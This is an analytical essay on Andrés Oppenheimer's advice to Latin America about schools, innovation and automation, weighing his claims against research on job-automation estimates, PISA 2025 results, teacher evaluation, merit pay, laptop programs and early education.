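# Andrés Oppenheimer's advice to Latin America on automation, education and innovation

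## What problem is Oppenheimer trying to solve, and how did his argument develop?

Andrés Oppenheimer is an Argentine-born journalist in the United States who has spent much of the past two decades telling Latin Americans that their countries are falling behind and what they should do about it. He first warned about neglected schools, then about a shortage of innovation, and then about automation, meaning the use of machines or software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to do tasks that people were paid to do. His advice has changed less than his warnings. He wants better schools, more scientists and engineers, workers who keep learning throughout their careers, and economies that sell new ideas as well as raw materials.

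Oppenheimer left Buenos Aires for the United States in 1976, took a master's degree in journalism at Columbia University and made his career at The Miami Herald, where he was a bureau chief, Latin America editor and foreign affairs columnist. He shared the 1987 Pulitzer Prize with the Herald team that uncovered the Iran-Contra scandal. His column also runs in La Nación in Argentina, El Mercurio in Chile, El Comercio in Peru and Reforma in Mexico, so his arguments reach readers across the region at about the same time. The Miami Herald was still publishing him in April 2026, but the note under his articles now describes him as a former journalist for the paper. Americas Quarterly's profile *Andrés Oppenheimer* (2026) lists him as an author, international columnist and anchor of "Oppenheimer Presenta" on CNN en Español.

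Oppenheimer works as a reporter, not an economist. For *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* (2018), he says he used the same method as in his earlier books. He traveled to leading research centers, interviewed the best-known authorities on his subject and then drew his own conclusions. He began in Oxford and went on to Silicon Valley, New York, Japan, South Korea, Israel and several countries in Europe and Latin America. This method gives readers concrete scenes, such as a Japanese hotel where robots checked him in. Visits to successful places show what those places do, but they cannot alone establish which practices caused the success, because a country that did the same things and stayed poor would probably not be on the itinerary.

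### From schools to innovation to jobs

The title of *¡Basta de historias!* ("Enough stories!", 2010) is a pun, since *historias* means both histories and tales, and the subtitle refers to Latin America's obsession with the past. Oppenheimer argued that the region's politicians were debating independence heroes and old grievances while Asian governments were planning for the next generation of schoolchildren. After visiting Finland, Singapore, India, China and Israel, he proposed twelve keys to progress, nearly all about education. He addressed the book mainly to the state, but he also wanted families and business leaders to press for better schools.

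Four years later, in *¡Crear o morir!* ("Create or die!", 2014), he asked why the region had produced no Steve Jobs. Better schooling was still necessary, but it no longer seemed enough. Latin America had talented people, but too few of them turned an idea into a product or a company. To illustrate how quickly the world was changing, he used examples such as drones that deliver pizzas and 3-D printers that make shoes, according to AS/COA's review. The book added entrepreneurs to his argument, along with five keys to innovation, several of which concern attitudes, such as how a society treats people who fail. Governments have much less control over such attitudes than over a curriculum, so his argument already begins to shift responsibility away from them.

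*¡Sálvese quien pueda!* made Oppenheimer's argument more urgent by shifting its concern from missed growth to livelihoods. If machines are about to take over routine work, a country with weak schools and little innovation will lose the jobs it has and lack the means to create others. The title is what people shout on a sinking ship, roughly "every man for himself", and it reflects a shift in audience from policymakers to individuals. In the prologue to the English edition, *The Robots Are Coming!*, Oppenheimer (2019) calls the most important question "what should each of us be doing to prepare ourselves". The epilogue lists ten kinds of work that he expects to survive, which is more useful to parents and students than to governments.

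The shift is partial. He closes the same prologue with the hope that readers will prepare "both as individuals and as nations". The review in New York Journal of Books, *The Robots Are Coming!*, lists the book's advice for individuals (lifelong learning and reinvention) and for society (a universal basic income and schools that put moral and creative development ahead of acquiring knowledge). Some of the 2010 argument is also nearly unchanged. Oppenheimer still contrasts Asian families' devotion to education with Western habits, a contrast that Publishers Weekly's review of *The Robots Are Coming!* (2018) dismisses as a sweeping generalization.

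Latin America is less prominent in the 2018 book. In the prologue, Oppenheimer mentions the region mainly when he asks whether automation will hit rich or emerging countries harder, and most of the examples come from the United States and Japan. This matters for anyone who wants to use the book as advice to the region, because its central number is also American.

### The 47% estimate

Oppenheimer writes that he had been unable to stop thinking about the future of work since an Oxford study found 47% of US jobs at risk. The study was *The Future of Employment* (2013), by economist Carl Benedikt Frey and machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. Oppenheimer thinks it became famous less for its thesis than for its ranking of 702 occupations by their chance of elimination, where lawyers, accountants and journalists could look up their own jobs.

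Frey and Osborne started from a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand according to whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of the tasks, given enough data. They then chose nine characteristics that they thought would make an occupation hard to automate, including manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They fitted a statistical model to the relationship between those characteristics and the 70 labels, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of the 702 occupations they studied. They classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high-risk, and these employed 47% of American workers.

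The figure therefore counts everyone working in occupations rated above 0.7, so an occupation rated 0.69 adds nobody to the total. "At risk" meant that the work could technically be automated, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, since that also depends on wages, the price of the machines, regulation and public resistance, and they did not count the new jobs that might appear.

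Oppenheimer does not maintain this distinction. On the first page of the prologue the jobs are "at risk", but a few pages later he says the researchers predicted that "47 percent of current jobs will disappear in the near future", a much stronger claim. He treats other forecasts in his opening chapter the same way. He reports that the consulting firm McKinsey warned of new technologies leaving 110 to 140 million office workers and professionals without work by 2025. McKinsey estimated that software could match the output of that many full-time workers, but did not equate this with the same number of dismissals. Oppenheimer also quotes a headline in which the research firm Forrester forecast that AI would eliminate 9% of US jobs in 2018, a year in which US employment grew.

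His company examples have a related problem. In the prologue, Oppenheimer writes that Instagram, with 13 employees, pushed Kodak, which once had 140,000, into bankruptcy. But when Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, Instagram was only about fifteen months old. Over the previous decade, digital cameras had destroyed the market for film, and Kodak had already cut most of its staff. The example does show that a new industry can employ far fewer people than the one it displaces, but Kodak's workers lost their jobs because their product stopped selling, not because their tasks were automated. Retraining them to work beside robots would not have saved the firm.

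The main technical objection to the 47% figure was that people with the same job title do different tasks, as the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn pointed out in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, yet only about a quarter of these clerks reported working without either teamwork or face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues started with Frey and Osborne's ratings and kept the 70% threshold for high risk, but used a survey in which individual workers described their own tasks. They found that 9% of jobs were at high risk, both across 21 members of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, and in the United States alone.

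Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini repeated the exercise for 32 countries in *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (2018) and arrived at 14%, with another 32% of jobs likely to change substantially without disappearing. Both papers came out before *¡Sálvese quien pueda!*, but Oppenheimer mentions neither in his prologue. Citing them would have removed the shock of his opening sentence, but it would have better supported much of his advice, because workers can retrain for a job that changes.

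None of these figures is a safe guide to the present, because they all rest on judgments made in 2013 about what computers could not do, especially originality and persuasion. Frey and Osborne revisited the question in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023) and accepted that the new systems had widened the range of work open to automation, including creative work. The objection about tasks still stands, since a job is still made up of many tasks, but the 9% estimate is out of date, as is the 47%.

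### How exposed is Latin America?

More recent research measures exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or change. An exposed worker may lose the job or may just do it faster, and estimates for Latin America differ greatly depending on which of these outcomes researchers count.

The most useful figures come from *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (2024), which Paweł Gmyrek, Hernan Winkler and Santiago Garganta wrote for the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank. They combined task-by-task scores of what generative AI can do with household and labor surveys from across the region. They found that between 26% and 38% of jobs had some exposure to generative AI, but only 2% to 5% were at risk of full automation, meaning that AI could do most of the job's tasks. In another 8% to 14%, AI could make the worker more productive while leaving a person in charge. The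 remaining exposed jobs could end up in either group as the technology and its uses develop. The ILO's refined global index of 2025 shows a similar gap worldwide, with about a quarter of workers in exposed occupations and 3.3% in the most exposed group.

So the regional figure closest to the fear in Oppenheimer's title is around one job in twenty or fewer. That is still millions of people, though not the workers a reader of his chapters on robots might expect. Gmyrek and his colleagues found exposure concentrated among urban, educated and better-paid workers in formal employment, with the risk of automation highest in fields such as banking, insurance and public administration. Language models pose little threat to street vendors or farm laborers. Informal work, which is very common in the region, therefore offers some protection from automation, but it comes without a registered contract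 or social insurance.

Another, less comforting result in the same paper favors Oppenheimer. Some 17 million jobs, nearly half of those that could gain from AI, cannot do so because the workers do not use computers or the internet at work. The clerks whose jobs AI could automate mostly do have computers and internet access, so poor infrastructure delays AI's benefits more than it delays job losses.

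The Inter-American Development Bank has published much more alarming figures. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), Manuel Benítez-Rueda and Eric Parrado had language models answer surveys as if they were experts and rate how likely AI was to replace each occupation. The average likelihood was 28% within one year, 38% within five and 44% within ten. Nothing close to 28% of jobs disappeared in the year that followed. The index may still rank occupations sensibly, but its percentages do not work as a forecast and should not be compared with the ILO and World Bank figures, which measure something different.

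Economists in the region have interpreted the evidence less pessimistically than Oppenheimer. In *Why AI May Be Better for Latin America Than You Think*, Eduardo Levy Yeyati recalls the earlier consensus that automation would replace middle-skilled workers, who would then compete for low-skilled jobs and push down wages in those jobs. He takes an International Monetary Fund report as a further sign that the region may lose less from AI than people had assumed. Like Oppenheimer, he considers the region poorly prepared.

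### Cautious optimism

Oppenheimer calls himself a "cautious optimist", but the English description of his book makes him sound less cautious than the Spanish one. According to the English description from his publisher, Penguin Random House, he believes that technology "will not create massive unemployment" and will instead drastically change what work looks like. The Spanish description says that technology will not *necessarily* create mass unemployment, which is closer to what he wrote. In his prologue, he observes that past technologies created more jobs than they destroyed, but says there is "no guarantee" that this will happen again. He writes that what he learned on his travels both surprised and scared him. He also warns readers not to take comfort from low American unemployment in 2018, since the damage could also come as a gradual fall in wages.

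The Publishers Weekly reviewer nonetheless found Oppenheimer too hopeful, complaining that he ends by asserting that the world will keep improving, despite some turbulence, and glosses over the reasons to doubt it. One such reason is that truck drivers could lose their whole occupation with no obvious replacement. He also praises massive open online courses without noting that many who enroll never finish, an awkward omission since his remedy is continual learning.

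That description of the book's mood is only half fair. Oppenheimer warns in the prologue of "an even more tumultuous place" if nobody finds a solution, and he links the discontent of workers in declining industries to the rise of nationalist parties and Donald Trump's election in 2016. The New York Journal of Books reviewer credits him with facing the short-term prospect squarely, including mass unemployment or underemployment, deeper inequality and possibly violence. The reviewer objects to the closing chapter, "Eventually, Automation Will Make the World a Better Place", which predicts on very little evidence that people will live better and have more leisure. The reviewer also notes that Oppenheimer interviewed few workers.

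That criticism is harder to answer. Oppenheimer seems to expect some bad decades followed by a better century, which is a consistent position. But he concedes that history doesn't guarantee the good ending, so he needs another reason to expect it, such as a mechanism that creates new jobs or a policy that shares out the gains. He would also have to show that it can work for the people who lose out first. Long-run optimism is irrelevant to a 50-year-old truck driver, who will have stopped working by then and needs to know whether the advice on schools, skills and retraining can be carried out in time.

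### The argument since 2018

His next book, *¡Cómo salir del pozo!* ("How to get out of the hole!", 2023), turned from jobs to the strategies that countries, companies and individuals use to pursue happiness. The rise of generative AI brought him back to the subject, though the threat now looked rather different. In his Herald column *The AI revolution is leaving Latin America behind*, Oppenheimer cites a study commissioned by the UN's economic commission for the region, which found that Latin America produces 6.3% of the world's output but accounts for 1.6% of global investment in AI. The region invests $2.6 billion a year, compared with $78 billion in the United States. Investment fell in Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Peru between 2019 and 2023.

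In 2018 Oppenheimer warned that automation was coming. In the column he warns that if Latin America adopts AI too slowly while the rest of the world moves ahead, it will suffer "massive job losses, slower economic growth and a new wave of migration". Call centers show how a country can lose jobs to AI it has not adopted. Several Latin American countries have courted them as employers, but Luis von Ahn, the Guatemalan-born founder of the language-learning company Duolingo, told Oppenheimer that they would probably vanish within five years. If a foreign client automates its customer service, the Latin American jobs disappear. This argument holds for work that the region exports, but it is much weaker for barbers and bus drivers, whose customers are local, and Oppenheimer does not distinguish between the two.

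By October 2026, he saw a way for the region to benefit from the boom. His Americas Quarterly article, *Can Latin America Become a Data Center Powerhouse?* (2026), presents building data centers as a major opportunity if the region invests in education and worker training, the same condition he set in 2010. Americas Quarterly also announces a forthcoming book by him on Latin America's future, which returns his focus to the region after two books that covered the whole world.

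## What does he want governments to change in schools?

*¡Basta de historias!* is entirely about better schooling, the condition that Oppenheimer now attaches to data centers. In the book, he writes that Latin American countries cannot compete without well-educated populations in an economy where software and drug patents earn far more than raw materials.

Not everyone accepts that education is the key to development. A 2017 column in El Comercio described this belief as a sacred rule that nobody questions, and cited the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann as a doubter. Many countries have greatly lengthened schooling without becoming rich. But Oppenheimer is mostly concerned with quality, and the OECD's *Foreword* to its latest test results describes test scores as a powerful predictor of long-run economic success. This supports his case but doesn't prove it, because rich countries can also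 afford better schools.

### Obsession with the past and "constructive paranoia"

Arévalo recounts in *¿Entre la educación y la historia en Latinoamérica?* that Oppenheimer opens the book with Latin American leaders exhuming national heroes, holding parades and quarreling over remains. Oppenheimer calls this a "necrological passion" that takes up much of their governments' energy. He sees the same preoccupation with the past in the universities. At the University of Buenos Aires, he counted 3,200 history students and 1,088 chemistry students.

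His harshest academic critic, Vanegas Carvajal, replies in *Las historias de Oppenheimer* (2012) that a country can study its history and still be competitive. China, India and Israel, all of which Oppenheimer holds up as models, know their past very well. Vanegas Carvajal also objects to Oppenheimer's praise for Chile, where engineering students far outnumber those in philosophy and sociology, and attributes this partly to the Pinochet dictatorship's murder of critical intellectuals.

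Oppenheimer's many anecdotes about leaders and bones do not establish that countries teach mathematics badly because they commemorate the past too much. Little else in the book depends on that claim, so Arévalo finds the provocative title misleading and reads the book as a comparison of school systems.

Oppenheimer wants countries to replace the obsession with "constructive paranoia". Reyes Ruiz and Ramírez Meda, in their review *¡Basta de historias!*, define this as a country's feeling that it is never doing enough and its constant need to compare itself with others at its level or above. In practice, it means taking international tests, publishing the results and debating them. Oppenheimer gives Mexico, Colombia and Argentina credit for taking the tests despite doing badly, and he asks why Cuba, with its reputation for good schools, doesn't take them.

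Mexico's education secretary, Esteban Moctezuma, later showed the opposite attitude. When PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, placed Mexico last among the organization's 36 members in 2018, he said the country should compare itself with Latin America, not with a club of rich countries, according to Mexico News Daily's *Student testing*. He had a point about budgets, but a country can lead Latin America and still have serious problems. Uruguay had the region's best mathematics score in 2025, and 58% of its students fell short of the minimum level.

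### The twelve keys

The book ends with twelve recommendations, which Vanegas Carvajal lists in order. Oppenheimer does not divide them by responsibility, but they call for action by quite different people:

| Who would have to act | Keys, numbered as in the book |
|---|---|
| Governments | 3. Invent an "educational GDP"; 4. Invest in early childhood education; 5. Train good teachers; 7. Offer salary incentives; 11. Attract high-tech investment |
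| Governments and universities | 10. Break out of educational isolation; 12. Promote "international education" |
| Parties, businesses, media and civic groups | 1. Look ahead; 2. Make education "everyone's task"; 6. Give teachers social status; 8. Make national pacts |
| Families | 9. Build a family culture of education |

The "educational GDP" would be a measure of learning that a country follows as closely as economic growth. Isolation refers mainly to universities that offer few joint degrees with foreign institutions and send few graduates abroad. The review *¡Basta de historias!*, by Noriega Aguilar, Hernández Hernández and Angulo Arjona, adds constructive paranoia as the thirteenth and last item, though it is better understood as the attitude behind the other twelve.

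Oppenheimer takes different lessons from different countries. Finland's President Tarja Halonen told him that the secret of moving from timber to high technology was "education, education and education", and he credits the country's success to its primary schools and its highly educated, respected teachers. Singapore also reserves teaching for its best candidates. He admires its use of English as the language of instruction and its vocational schools, which are well equipped despite having less prestige than universities. He points to Chinese and Indian families' willingness to spend time and money on their children's studies, including after-school tutoring. He also uses China as an example of opening universities to foreign partners.

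These models do not form a single plan for schools. Finnish children do well without the evening tutoring and high-stakes exams that Oppenheimer describes in Asia, so neither can be essential. Finland and Singapore both select teachers carefully, which makes keys 5 and 6 more persuasive than the praise for cramming.

Even a selective teaching profession isn't enough to keep a country at the top. Finland averaged 563 points in science in 2006, shortly before Oppenheimer's research. By 2025 its average had fallen to 504, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, although teaching there had remained selective.

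Arévalo and Vanegas Carvajal doubt that Latin America should copy Singapore or India. They object that Singapore puts heavy pressure on small children and allows few political freedoms, and that India gave a few people a scientific education while mass illiteracy persisted. They go too far when they also call Singapore corrupt, since it regularly ranks among the world's least corrupt countries. Their objection to India is stronger, because a region as unequal as Latin America has reason to avoid a model that mainly served the upper castes. Arévalo finds the book's Latin American cases more useful, especially Brazil, where business and government worked together on schools.

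### Why he does not expect governments to lead

Most of the keys need a ministry to carry them out, yet Oppenheimer thinks the push for quality will never come from governments. At a talk in Madrid reported by Garcinuño, he said that improving education takes about 20 years, while governments think in terms of four to six. He added that a chief of staff will tell a president who wants better schools that they do not show up in the photo, but a bridge does. In *Entrevista a Andrés Oppenheimer* (Patiño, 2017), he made the same point about teacher training, which offers no ribbon to cut. He therefore thinks business leaders, academics and journalists have to create the pressure.

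His favorite example is Brazil's Todos pela Educação ("All for Education"). As he tells it, 50 of the country's biggest business figures each put $50,000 into a foundation, agreed not to name it after anyone, and hired educators to draw up a 20-year plan. They enlisted media owners, an advertising agency and well-known artists to persuade the public that education leads to opportunity. Education rose from thirteenth to second among Brazilians' concerns in opinion polls, and President Lula's government adopted the whole program shortly before leaving office.

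The story is good evidence that a campaign can change a government's priorities, but weaker evidence that it can improve learning. In 2025, nearly two decades after the movement began, Brazil scored 377 in mathematics, only seven points above the Latin American average. Voters' concern about education has not been enough to produce good schools, though nobody knows how Brazil would have done without the campaign.

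Oppenheimer's favorite statistic for shaming governments also needs correction. In Madrid he said that children have 240 days of school a year in Japan and 220 in South Korea, compared with 180 in most of Latin America, before subtracting days lost to strikes. But both Asian countries had already dropped regular Saturday classes by then, and their school years had shrunk to around 200 days or fewer. Mexico's official calendar was about as long, at 200 days by his own count. Latin American children do lose lessons to strikes and long weekends, but the calendar explains much less of the gap than he suggested.

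### The quarrel with teachers' unions

Oppenheimer sees teachers' unions, as well as governments, as a political obstacle to better schools. In the 2010 book he describes Mexican education as controlled by an all-powerful union, the SNTE, which blocks reform and makes it impossible to fire even a terrible teacher. He reports that 70% of graduates from teacher-training colleges failed the exam for teaching posts. He praises Colombia for overcoming union opposition and for keeping one education minister for eight years.

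He repeated the charge in an interview with Patiño during a teachers' strike in Peru in 2017. He said union leaders "refuse evaluations, they refuse merit pay", and are holding education back in most of the region. Merit pay depends partly on evaluations or pupils' results. Oppenheimer admitted that he did not know the details of the Peruvian strike, which seriously weakens any judgment he made about it. He usually blames the leaders rather than the teachers, but later in the interview he said that people must be convinced that teachers are depriving their children of the right to study.

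Peru's strikers wanted higher salaries and objected to performance evaluations that could cost them their jobs. A teacher can reasonably object to these and still accept other evaluations, such as those that lead to training. Vanegas Carvajal sees a political bias in Oppenheimer's treatment of unions and complains that he interviews presidents and business leaders at length but very few academics. The critics are divided on Mexico, however. Arévalo accepts Oppenheimer's picture of a union complicit in a system where people buy and inherit teaching posts.

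Mexico put much of Oppenheimer's program into law in 2013. President Enrique Peña Nieto's reform awarded teaching posts and promotions through competitive exams and required serving teachers to be evaluated periodically. Those who failed three times would be removed from the classroom. The CNTE, a dissident wing of the teachers' union with its base in poor southern states, resisted most fiercely. Its members called the evaluation punitive and said the reform was a change in labor law disguised as education policy. They also argued that teachers in remote Indigenous communities could not be judged by a standard exam. Congress repealed the reform in 2019, under President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and teachers can no longer lose their jobs because of evaluations.

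The reform did not last long enough to show its effect on a full generation of pupils, but there is better evidence on its separate parts. Ricardo Estrada's *Rules versus Discretion in Public Service* (2019) compared Mexican teachers hired through an exam with others hired through a discretionary process in which the union took part. Pupils learned more from the teachers hired by exam. This supports Oppenheimer on the sale and inheritance of posts, probably his most serious accusation.

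Merit pay has a poorer record. In *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers* (2015), Jere Behrman and colleagues randomly assigned 88 Mexican high schools to four groups. Only students could earn money for good results on mathematics tests in one group, only teachers in another, and students, teachers and school administrators in a third. The fourth group received nothing. Scores rose most where all three could earn money and less where only students could. Paying teachers alone had no effect.

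Peru tried bonuses on a national scale. Its Bono Escuela ranked comparable secondary schools by their eighth graders' results and gave every teacher and principal in the top fifth more than a month's extra salary. Cristina Bellés-Obrero and María Lombardi, in *Teacher Performance Pay and Student Learning* (2022), found no effect on learning. Chile has had a similar competition between schools since the 1990s, and Dante Contreras and Tomás Rau found gains there in *Tournament Incentives for Teachers* (2012), though their study lacked the random assignment that makes the Mexican trial so informative. Oppenheimer presents evaluation and merit pay as a package, but the regional evidence supports using exams to choose teachers much more clearly than it supports bonuses.

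### Starting earlier

Early childhood education gets less attention than unions in Oppenheimer's interviews, perhaps because it is less contentious. The evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for merit pay.

In the 1990s Argentina built many new preschool classrooms, faster in some areas than in others. In *The Effect of Pre-Primary Education on Primary School Performance* (2009), Samuel Berlinski, Sebastián Galiani and Paul Gertler used these differences to compare children who had a better or worse chance of getting a preschool place. One year of preschool raised third-grade test scores by about 8% of the average. Pupils also paid more attention and participated more in class.

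Help at an even younger age can have lasting effects. In a Jamaican trial, health workers visited the homes of stunted toddlers every week for two years and showed mothers how to play with them to develop their skills. Gertler and other colleagues, in *Labor Market Returns to an Early Childhood Stimulation Intervention in Jamaica* (2014), found that these children earned 25% more than the comparison group 20 years later. The trial covered only 129 children, and a government would struggle to maintain the quality of the visits if it expanded them to hundreds of thousands. The investment also takes decades to show results, so it fits Oppenheimer's complaint about the bridge and the photo.

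### Teachers after the machines

In *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* (2018), Oppenheimer asks what teachers will be needed for. Search engines and virtual assistants, he writes, have already overtaken them as transmitters of knowledge. His chapter on teachers begins with Professor Einstein, a 35-centimeter robot that rolls its eyes and sticks out its tongue. He expects such machines to become endlessly patient tutors, available at any hour and able to adapt lessons to each child. Their sensors might even judge how well a child understands from changes in tone of voice or pupil dilation, which would reduce the need for exams.

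Teachers would become motivators, academic advisers, moral guides and something close to personal therapists. They would teach curiosity, initiative, teamwork and ethical conduct, and help children find a passion. In "flipped" classes, pupils would study the material at home, with a robot or a virtual-reality headset, and do their exercises at school with the teacher and classmates.

This changes his 2010 program more than Oppenheimer acknowledges. At that time he wanted teachers to know more and governments to measure what pupils learned. If machines teach mathematics and history, and teachers mainly develop character, pupils' test scores become a poor basis for teachers' pay. The flipped class also requires a quiet home with a working device and an internet connection, which many poor Latin American families lack.

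The region has already tried part of this idea on a large scale. Under the One Laptop per Child program, Uruguay and then Peru gave schoolchildren small, sturdy computers to use in class and at home. Oppenheimer visited both countries for *¡Basta de historias!*. He asked whether malnourished children needed computers, but concluded that the programs had the merit of breaking the inertia in education and that teachers would need training to make use of them.

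Researchers tested Peru's program by assigning rural primary schools to it at random. Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, looked at 318 schools after 15 months. The number of computers per pupil had risen from 0.12 to 1.18, and children were using them much more at school and at home, but their scores in mathematics and language had not improved.

A follow-up study, *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), used ten years of records from 531 schools and found no significant long-term effect on academic performance, completion of primary or secondary school, or university enrollment. There were some signs that pupils moved up through the grades more slowly. Children did become better at using computers, which has some value in itself.

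Oppenheimer was right that teachers mattered, but preparing them to use technology was harder than he implied. Teachers in the Peruvian schools received some training, yet their digital skills did not improve and they used little technology in class. Cueto and colleagues now recommend research on how to build technology into everyday teaching, possibly with AI that adapts to each pupil.

Uruguay had better connections and richer schools than rural Peru, and its program, Plan Ceibal, reached every public primary school by 2009. *El impacto en el aprendizaje del programa Una Laptop por Niño* (2014), by Gioia de Melo, Alina Machado and Alfonso Miranda, compared children who had owned the laptops for different lengths of time and found no effect on mathematics or reading either.

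An AI tutor can do far more than a 2009 laptop, so Oppenheimer's robots might still work despite these results. But the results suggest that it is risky to buy the machines before deciding how teachers will use them. In the 2025 PISA data, the OECD (2026) found that students who did not use AI to draft their writing assignments outperformed those who did. Among frequent users, those who used AI to help them learn and had been taught to judge its answers tended to do better than those without such guidance. This may be because stronger students use AI more sensibly, but the pattern fits Oppenheimer's view that teachers remain necessary.

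### The region in PISA 2025

The OECD published the latest PISA results in September 2026, from tests of 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. All 13 Latin American participants scored below the OECD average in mathematics, reading and science. These figures come from *PISA en América Latina y el Caribe 2025*, an Inter-American Development Bank brief by Arias Ortiz, Giambruno and colleagues.

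| | Mathematics | Reading | Science | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 463 | 461 | 482 | 88% |
| Latin American average | 370 | 389 | 399 | 77% |
| Uruguay | 405 | 423 | 445 | 76% |
| Chile | 403 | 436 | 442 | 95% |
| Mexico | 388 | 408 | 414 | 69% |
| Colombia | 381 | 399 | 414 | 75% |
| Guatemala | 334 | 337 | 351 | 55% |

No Latin American country improved significantly in mathematics or reading after 2022, according to La Prensa's *PISA 2025* (2026). MercoPress's *América Latina retrocede en PISA 2025 y Argentina firma su peor resultado* (2026) reports that Argentina had its worst results since 2006 and that only 24% of its students reached the basic level in mathematics, compared with 65% across the OECD. Mexico lost seven points in both mathematics and reading. Uruguay was the main exception, with its best science score ever.

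Latin America remains far behind, so Oppenheimer is still right to be alarmed about its level of learning. His account of a region that stagnates while others advance fits recent results less well. Since 2015, average scores across the OECD have fallen by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics, with declines in many of the countries Latin America was supposed to catch up with.

Arias Ortiz and colleagues estimate that the region is four years of schooling behind the OECD in science, counting 20 points as a year. The OECD suggests 20 points as a typical year's progress at around age 15, but warns against applying the figure mechanically to gaps between countries. Rankings also leave out 15-year-olds who are not in school or have not reached seventh grade, about two million of the nearly nine million in the participating Latin American countries. Uruguay and Chile look equal in science,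 but Chile's result represents almost all of its teenagers and Uruguay's about three quarters. A country's average may fall for a good reason, such as more poor children attending school.

Latin American countries also spend much less on education, an average of $38,000 on each student up to age 15, adjusted for prices, compared with an OECD average of $134,000. Moctezuma's complaint about the rich countries' club is therefore partly justified. But Latin American countries generally do worse than their spending would predict. Türkiye spends about as much as they do and scores almost 100 points higher in science, which makes it a more useful rival than Singapore for constructive paranoia.

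A minister cannot tell from the scores which Turkish policy to copy. The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* points out that PISA reflects everything students have learned up to age 15, so the scores don't isolate the effect of one policy. The Mexican students who took the test in 2025 had started primary school under Peña Nieto's reform, lived through its repeal and then spent months at home during the pandemic, and the effects of the three cannot be separated in their scores. To find out whether a bonus, a laptop or a year of preschool helps, a government has to give it to some schools before others and compare the results, as Peru did with its computers.

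## What does he tell workers to learn, and can they retrain?

In *¡Sálvese quien pueda!*, Oppenheimer advises adults and university students to combine technical knowledge with soft skills such as creativity, communication and teamwork, and to keep updating both throughout their careers. In Americas Quarterly's *Is Latin America Ready for the Robot Revolution?*, he says "we all need a plan B", whether we work in a factory or anywhere else.

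### Which work does he expect to shrink or grow?

Oppenheimer takes his list of shrinking occupations mainly from Frey and Osborne's ranking. He puts telephone salespeople, insurance agents and auditors at the top, with a 99% chance of replacement, followed closely by loan officers, cashiers, receptionists and cooks. He does not always copy the ranking accurately. For example, he gives truck drivers 96%, but Frey and Osborne gave drivers of heavy trucks 79%.

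Waiters were also near the top, which surprised Oppenheimer. He asked Osborne how a machine could handle a customer who wants to swap one dish for another. Osborne replied that the result had surprised the researchers too, because they had labeled waitressing as one of the jobs least open to automation, but their model rated it as routine work. Oppenheimer came to accept this rating, partly because tablets already take orders at chains such as McDonald's. The rating could equally be wrong, since restaurants with tablets still need someone to carry the plates and handle complaints.

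Oppenheimer then goes through the economy one profession at a time, and his expectations are more varied than the ranking suggests:

| Field | Work he expects to shrink | Work he expects to last or grow |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Routine diagnosis | Explaining results to patients, psychology, psychiatry |
| Law | Contract review by junior lawyers | More complex legal work |
| Banking and shops | Branch staff, cashiers, sales assistants | Advising customers, shops that offer an experience |
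| Factories and transport | Assembly work, driving | Installing and repairing robots |
| Entertainment and sport | Film extras | Actors, musicians, sports nutritionists |

In an earlier column, Oppenheimer also predicted strong demand for data analysts, engineers, computer specialists and mathematicians. He thinks Zumba trainers may do well too, since people with more free time will want exercise classes.

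Employers in the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) agree with him about cashiers and clerks, whose jobs they expect to be among the fastest to decline. They also expect jobs for data and AI specialists to grow quickly. But in absolute numbers, they expect some of the largest gains among farmworkers, delivery drivers and construction workers, whose work is far from the fields he recommends.

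Employer surveys like the World Economic Forum's are an unreliable basis for choosing a career. Oppenheimer's column relied on an earlier Forum survey of 371 employers, which forecast a net loss of 5.1 million jobs within five years. The 2025 edition forecasts a net gain of 78 million jobs by 2030.

His hopes for creative work now look the weakest. According to Cipolla, Oppenheimer argues in *Sálvese quien pueda*, his book about the future of work, that machines can never take creativity from people. Colombia's president at the time, Iván Duque, was also counting on cultural industries to create jobs. But generative AI now writes songs and makes pictures and videos. Live performance should hold up better, and Oppenheimer pointed out that concerts had become musicians' main source of income. Still, a few stars earn much of the money in entertainment, so the industry is unlikely to support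 many former bank clerks.

### A dermatologist and a parking cashier

Oppenheimer's advice is most useful when he looks at the tasks within a job. His best example is the dermatologist, who until now studied only medicine and spent much of the day examining marks on skin to decide which might be cancerous. He writes that phone apps can now judge them instantly from a photograph. His account divides the job roughly like this:

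| Task | Who does it in future | What the doctor has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Telling harmless marks from suspicious ones | Software | Statistics, to make sense of the results |
| Treating skin cancer | The doctor, helped by algorithms and robots | Cancer therapies and perhaps some robotics |
| Explaining the diagnosis and supporting the patient | The doctor | Communication and empathy |

The apps were not yet as good as he suggested. In *Algorithm Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Risk of Skin Cancer in Adults* (2020), Karoline Freeman and colleagues reviewed nine studies of six apps and concluded that patients could not rely on the apps to detect every melanoma. Diagnostic software has improved greatly since then, and his division of the work still makes sense. He also distinguishes tasks from jobs. The investor Vinod Khosla predicts that technology will take over about 80% of what doctors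 do, and Oppenheimer explains that this does not mean 80% of doctors will be out of work.

But the example contradicts another piece of advice in the book. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher at Oxford, gave Oppenheimer a half-joking rule that if you can easily explain your job, a machine can do it. Experienced dermatologists often struggle to explain how they recognize a dangerous mole, yet software learned to recognize them from thousands of labeled pictures. Workers would do better to ask whether many recorded examples of their task exist and whether someone can easily check the results.

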